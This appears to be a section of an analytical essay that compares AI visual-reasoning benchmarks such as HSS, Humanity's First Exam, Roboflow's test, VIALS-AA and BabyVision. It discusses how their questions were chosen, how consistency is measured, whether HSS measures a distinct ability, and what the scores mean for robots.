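### Easier questions, chosen differently

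Many of the First Exam's questions contain no picture, which might seem to explain the high scores. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 prompts with images and 228 with text alone. Suppose a model scores 96% and all its errors fall on the prompts with images. Its accuracy on those prompts is then

1 − 0.04 × 544/316 = 93.1%

So the text questions are not hiding poor results on the pictures.

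The First Exam's questions about its pictures differ from those in HSS. One is about how many coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them, and another is about the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. HSS reviewers would have rejected both because a careful look is enough to answer them. Two of the First Exam's categories, on cause and effect and on everyday physics, are closer to HSS, but together they contain only 24 of the 544 prompts.

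Roboflow's questions require more inference. According to the company, no image contains the answer in writing, and the model has to combine several visual facts. In one sample question, the model must count the appointments in a weekly timetable that suit a patient who can come only at or after 11:00. In another, it must work out a horizontal distance on a technical drawing to three decimal places. A person who had never seen the timetable could answer the first question if someone read the timetable aloud. Guo and colleagues distinguish HSS from academic tests with pictures on this basis, because a complete enough description would preserve the problem in those tests.

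One of Roboflow's samples would fit into HSS almost unchanged. It shows a white sedan after a collision, and the model must say which side of the front was hit, from the driver's point of view. HSS has 50 questions about what things look like from another position, and GPT-6 Astra got 22 of them right in a single attempt at its highest effort setting.

The makers also chose their questions differently. Kelly and colleagues kept a draft question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. A question could therefore qualify with 19 correct answers out of 20, and the panel included a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the filter kept many questions that a good model rarely misses. The HSS reviewers selected for human agreement and threw out questions whose answers were already shown in the picture, which probably removed many of the questions that models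 find easiest.

Grading makes a smaller difference. Roboflow's sample questions require a number or a choice from a short list, while an HSS reply must meet a rubric, and 28.5% of the rubrics have more than one criterion. Even if GPT-6 Astra failed every task with more than one criterion only because the rubric was too strict, its score on the other 71.5% of tasks would be 53.6/71.5, or 75%. That is still well below its successor's 92% on Roboflow's test.

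### Getting it right every time

The First Exam's main measure is much stricter than the one in HSS. Its prompts come in 136 families of four closely related variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly over repeated attempts. The top five models average 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and then Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

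Weaker models lose far more. Kelly and colleagues plot 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the lowest passes 18.6% of the families. All 12 pass at least 98.5% when one success in four tries is enough, so the models can nearly always find the answer, but many don't find it reliably.

The figure of 85.8% is also evidence of how errors are distributed. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get all four attempts at each of four prompts correct in 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families. The top five do much better, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families that they miss repeatedly.

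A single-attempt score on HSS doesn't show whether a model fails the same questions every time. A model that scores 50% could always be right on half of the questions, or be right half of the time on all of them. Three models missed the six questions in Elorian's announcement on every attempt. Scale could work out the mix of consistent and occasional failures for the whole benchmark from the three attempts it recorded per task.

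Consistency matters a good deal on another visual test, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026). Its 161 questions are about scientific images, such as the bands on a gel, and models answer them using tools for cropping and measuring. Each model tries every question three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro both solve about three quarters of the questions at least once, but GPT-6 Astra scores 63% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 45%. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 64%.

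GPT-6 Astra's single-attempt accuracy on these images of laboratory gels must lie between 63% and about 75%. On HSS, it scored 59.3% with tools. The two experiments used different software, so the comparison is rough, but the model appears to read gels at least as well as everyday scenes such as a queue for ice cream, which would be unusual for a person.

### The tests that came before

Guo and colleagues place HSS among several earlier benchmarks. The table gives the main difference in each case.

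| Earlier test | Subject of the questions | What is different in HSS |
|---|---|---|
| Visual Commonsense Reasoning (2019), VisualCOMET (2020), Sherlock (2022) | Intentions, earlier events and likely continuations | Physical, spatial and abstract questions too; answers that reviewers consider forced |
| SimpleBench (2024) | Common sense about space, time and people, in text only | The model has to get the facts from a picture |
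| ZeroBench (2025), VisualToolBench (2025) | Hard visual problems on which cropping and zooming help | Tools serve to diagnose failures |
| BabyVision (2026) | Basic visual skills | Questions about what a scene implies |

Visual Commonsense Reasoning and Sherlock are the tests most similar to HSS. According to Guo and colleagues, both focus on social and narrative matters and give credit for plausible completions, often chosen from a list of options. Although a list makes a test easier to mark, it also makes it easier to pass, because a model can eliminate the worst options without understanding the scene. HSS requires the model to produce the answer itself.

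HSS is meant to accept only forced answers, but the wording of some questions doesn't meet that standard. HSS differs more clearly in breadth, since most of its questions are not about people's minds or social roles.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 22 kinds of question, written so that knowledge of language helps as little as possible. When it was released in January, the best model scored 49.7% and adults scored 94.1%. That 44-point gap is close to the 40-point gap on HSS nine months later, which was measured with newer models. The January models would presumably have done worse on HSS than GPT-6 Astra did, so HSS is probably harder than *BabyVision* for a given model.

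BabyVision and HSS overlap more than Guo and colleagues suggest when they say that BabyVision tests what is in the picture and HSS tests what is not. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* lists BabyVision's four areas as telling similar patterns apart, following lines through mazes, judging space, and recognising patterns after rotation or reflection. Judging space includes counting blocks that are hidden behind other blocks. The HSS question about the plough mostly depends on seeing that a chain in the picture is taut.

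SimpleBench is useful as a control. A model that misjudges who is next in a queue may have misread the photograph, or it may not know how queues work. Researchers could describe the same scene in words and ask again. If the model then answered correctly, the problem would be in reading the photograph. If it still failed, the problem would be a lack of common sense. This would not work for every question in HSS, because some of the evidence is hard to describe without giving the answer away.

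ZeroBench and VisualToolBench led Guo and colleagues to run their experiment with tools. Xingang Guo was also the first author of the VisualToolBench paper. The experiment had mixed results, as did individual runs recorded by Artificial Analysis. On a question about the molecular weight of a protein spot on a gel, GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and answered correctly in six turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, looked at 20 images, drew grids and reference lines, and got it wrong. It seems to have measured the printed label "22" and its arrow instead of the faint spot beside them. Claude failed in much the same way during its long inspection of the light bulb in HSS, where it carefully measured the wrong thing.

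### How quickly such gaps have closed

On some other tests, a gap of 40 points between people and models has not lasted long. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026) describes a test, tracked by Epoch AI, in which a model has to find the mistake in a piece of IKEA furniture from one photograph. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% in September 2026. *Technical Performance*, a chapter from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that leading models gained 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year. It also notes that tests meant to stay hard for years now last only months.

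If scores on HSS rose as fast as scores on Humanity's Last Exam did, the remaining gap of about 38 points would close in roughly 15 months. At the rate seen on the furniture test, it would close in about seven months. These figures give only a sense of scale, because people tend to write about the tests on which scores have jumped.

Progress on one visual test does not necessarily carry over to others. GPT-6 Astra reached 80% on the furniture task, which requires working out a three-dimensional structure from a flat photograph and comparing it with the correct assembly. In a single attempt at full effort on HSS, it correctly answered 23 of 41 questions about whether things fit or work together and six of 27 about reach. It could not tell that two more books would fit on a shelf, although it can often find a misplaced panel in one.

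So the skill carried over only in part, if at all. Researchers would need to run the best models of November 2025 on HSS to find out how much. If those models scored 20%, much of the improvement in spatial judgment between then and September would have carried over to HSS. A score near 50% would mean that developers had mostly improved something narrower, such as the ability to compare an object with a known plan.

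### Whether HSS measures a distinct ability

Guo and colleagues conclude that intuitive visual reasoning is "a distinct and largely unexplored dimension of visual intelligence". They infer this from people's lead over the models and from the modest effect of longer reasoning and tools. But a low score shows only that a test is hard. The same pupil can score 97% on an easy arithmetic test and 55% on a difficult one without the difficult test measuring a separate ability.

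There is another reason why the effect of longer reasoning is weak evidence that HSS tests intuition. Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning helps much less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks. If it also does little for a model that miscounts coffee mugs, then a small benefit on HSS doesn't indicate intuition and may be common to tasks in which a model has to get something right from a picture.

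The errors also suggest that HSS partly measures perception. On the First Exam, 73% of wrong answers come from misperceiving the image, and Rojas gives the two largest groups as mistakes about position, direction or path (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). The share on HSS is similar if missed cues count as perception errors, although the two teams labelled errors by different rules. If models fail HSS mostly because they misread the image, better perception should raise their scores, and HSS can't be as independent of perception tests as the paper's word "orthogonal" implies.

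Correlations between tests would be better evidence of a distinct ability, especially if the models that do well on HSS were not the ones that do well on other visual tests. Within HSS, the scores in the paper's main table for the four domains correlate with each other at between 0.81 and 0.89 across the 25 models. A model that is good at judging physical scenes is usually good at judging people too, though there are exceptions, such as GPT-6 Astra's poor result on reach.

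This fits the idea of one ability behind all four domains. It fits equally well with the simpler idea that some models are better than others at almost everything. To separate the two, researchers would have to remove the effect of general capability. Let *a* be the correlation between HSS and another visual test, *b* the correlation between HSS and a measure of general capability, and *c* the correlation between the other test and that measure. The correlation that remains is

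(*a* − *bc*)/√((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²))

With *a* = 0.85 and both *b* and *c* at 0.9, the partial correlation is only 0.21, so a strong correlation between two tests can mostly disappear. If intuitive visual reasoning is a distinct ability, the partial correlation should be close to zero between HSS and tests of plain perception, and clearly positive between HSS and tests such as Sherlock.

The choice of the other test matters. Single-attempt scores on the First Exam are no use for this comparison, because the leading models are within two points of each other and their order is partly luck. The family scores, which range from 18.6% to 92.4%, would work much better. Roboflow's test would too, with scores from 25% to 94%, although each score comes from a single run on only 151 questions and is therefore uncertain by several points.

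The comparison also needs many models. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 53.6%, 46.6% and 44.6% on HSS, and 63%, 59% and 61% on the scientific images of VIALS-AA. GPT-6 Astra leads on both, but the order of the other two is reversed. With only three models and differences as small as two points, these scores are compatible with almost any true correlation between the tests.

Training experiments could show more than correlations can about whether BabyVision and HSS test separate skills. Researchers could train one copy of an open model on BabyVision's kind of question and another on HSS's kind, then test both copies on new questions of each kind. If each copy improved only on the kind it was trained on, the two kinds would depend on at least partly separate skills. If both copies improved on both kinds, the distinction would be of little use to developers. Shahgir and colleagues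 ran a small experiment of this type when they taught a model to compare shapes directly and found that it also got better at mazes. That result favours a shared skill, but comparing shapes is much more like solving a maze than like understanding a scene such as an office meeting.

The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. HSS contains questions that other popular tests leave out, and models do badly on them. It is still unclear whether they do badly because they lack one particular ability.

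### From test scores to robots and other products

Guo and colleagues want HSS to be relevant to machines that work among people, which need more than accuracy. On the furniture test, GPT-6 Astra's score of 80% would make it a helpful guide for someone putting up a shelf, but Epoch AI considers it still too slow to give advice during assembly, according to gen-ai.news.

Roboflow publishes response times, which differ much more than the scores do. Gemini 4 Neon scores 94.0% at high effort, taking 27 seconds per question, and 92.9% at low effort, taking 13 seconds. GPT-6.2 Sol scores 92.3% at low effort in 4.4 seconds. A company choosing a model for a warehouse robot would have good reason to accept a score 1.7 points lower in return for the faster responses. GPT-6 Astra's lead on HSS depended on high reasoning effort, so much of that lead would probably disappear in a robot that had no time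 for long reasoning.

Errors also accumulate over a long job. At 97% accuracy per step, with independent errors, a task of 23 steps fails more often than it succeeds, since 0.97²³ is just under one half. At 54%, a task of only two steps does. These estimates are too pessimistic if a real machine notices and corrects its mistakes, as it may. But it may also repeat the same misreading every time it passes the same staircase, and an average over single questions does not reveal that. Kelly and colleagues' family measure is therefore more useful to a buyer than pass@1.

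To test directly whether HSS predicts performance, researchers would run several models in the same robot, with the same cameras and control software, and count how often each one blocks someone's way or hands over the wrong object. With eight models, the correlation between these counts and the HSS scores would have to be stronger than about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance. It would also have to be stronger than the correlation between the counts and scores on an ordinary test of general capability. Otherwise a buyer could learn just as much from the ordinary test.
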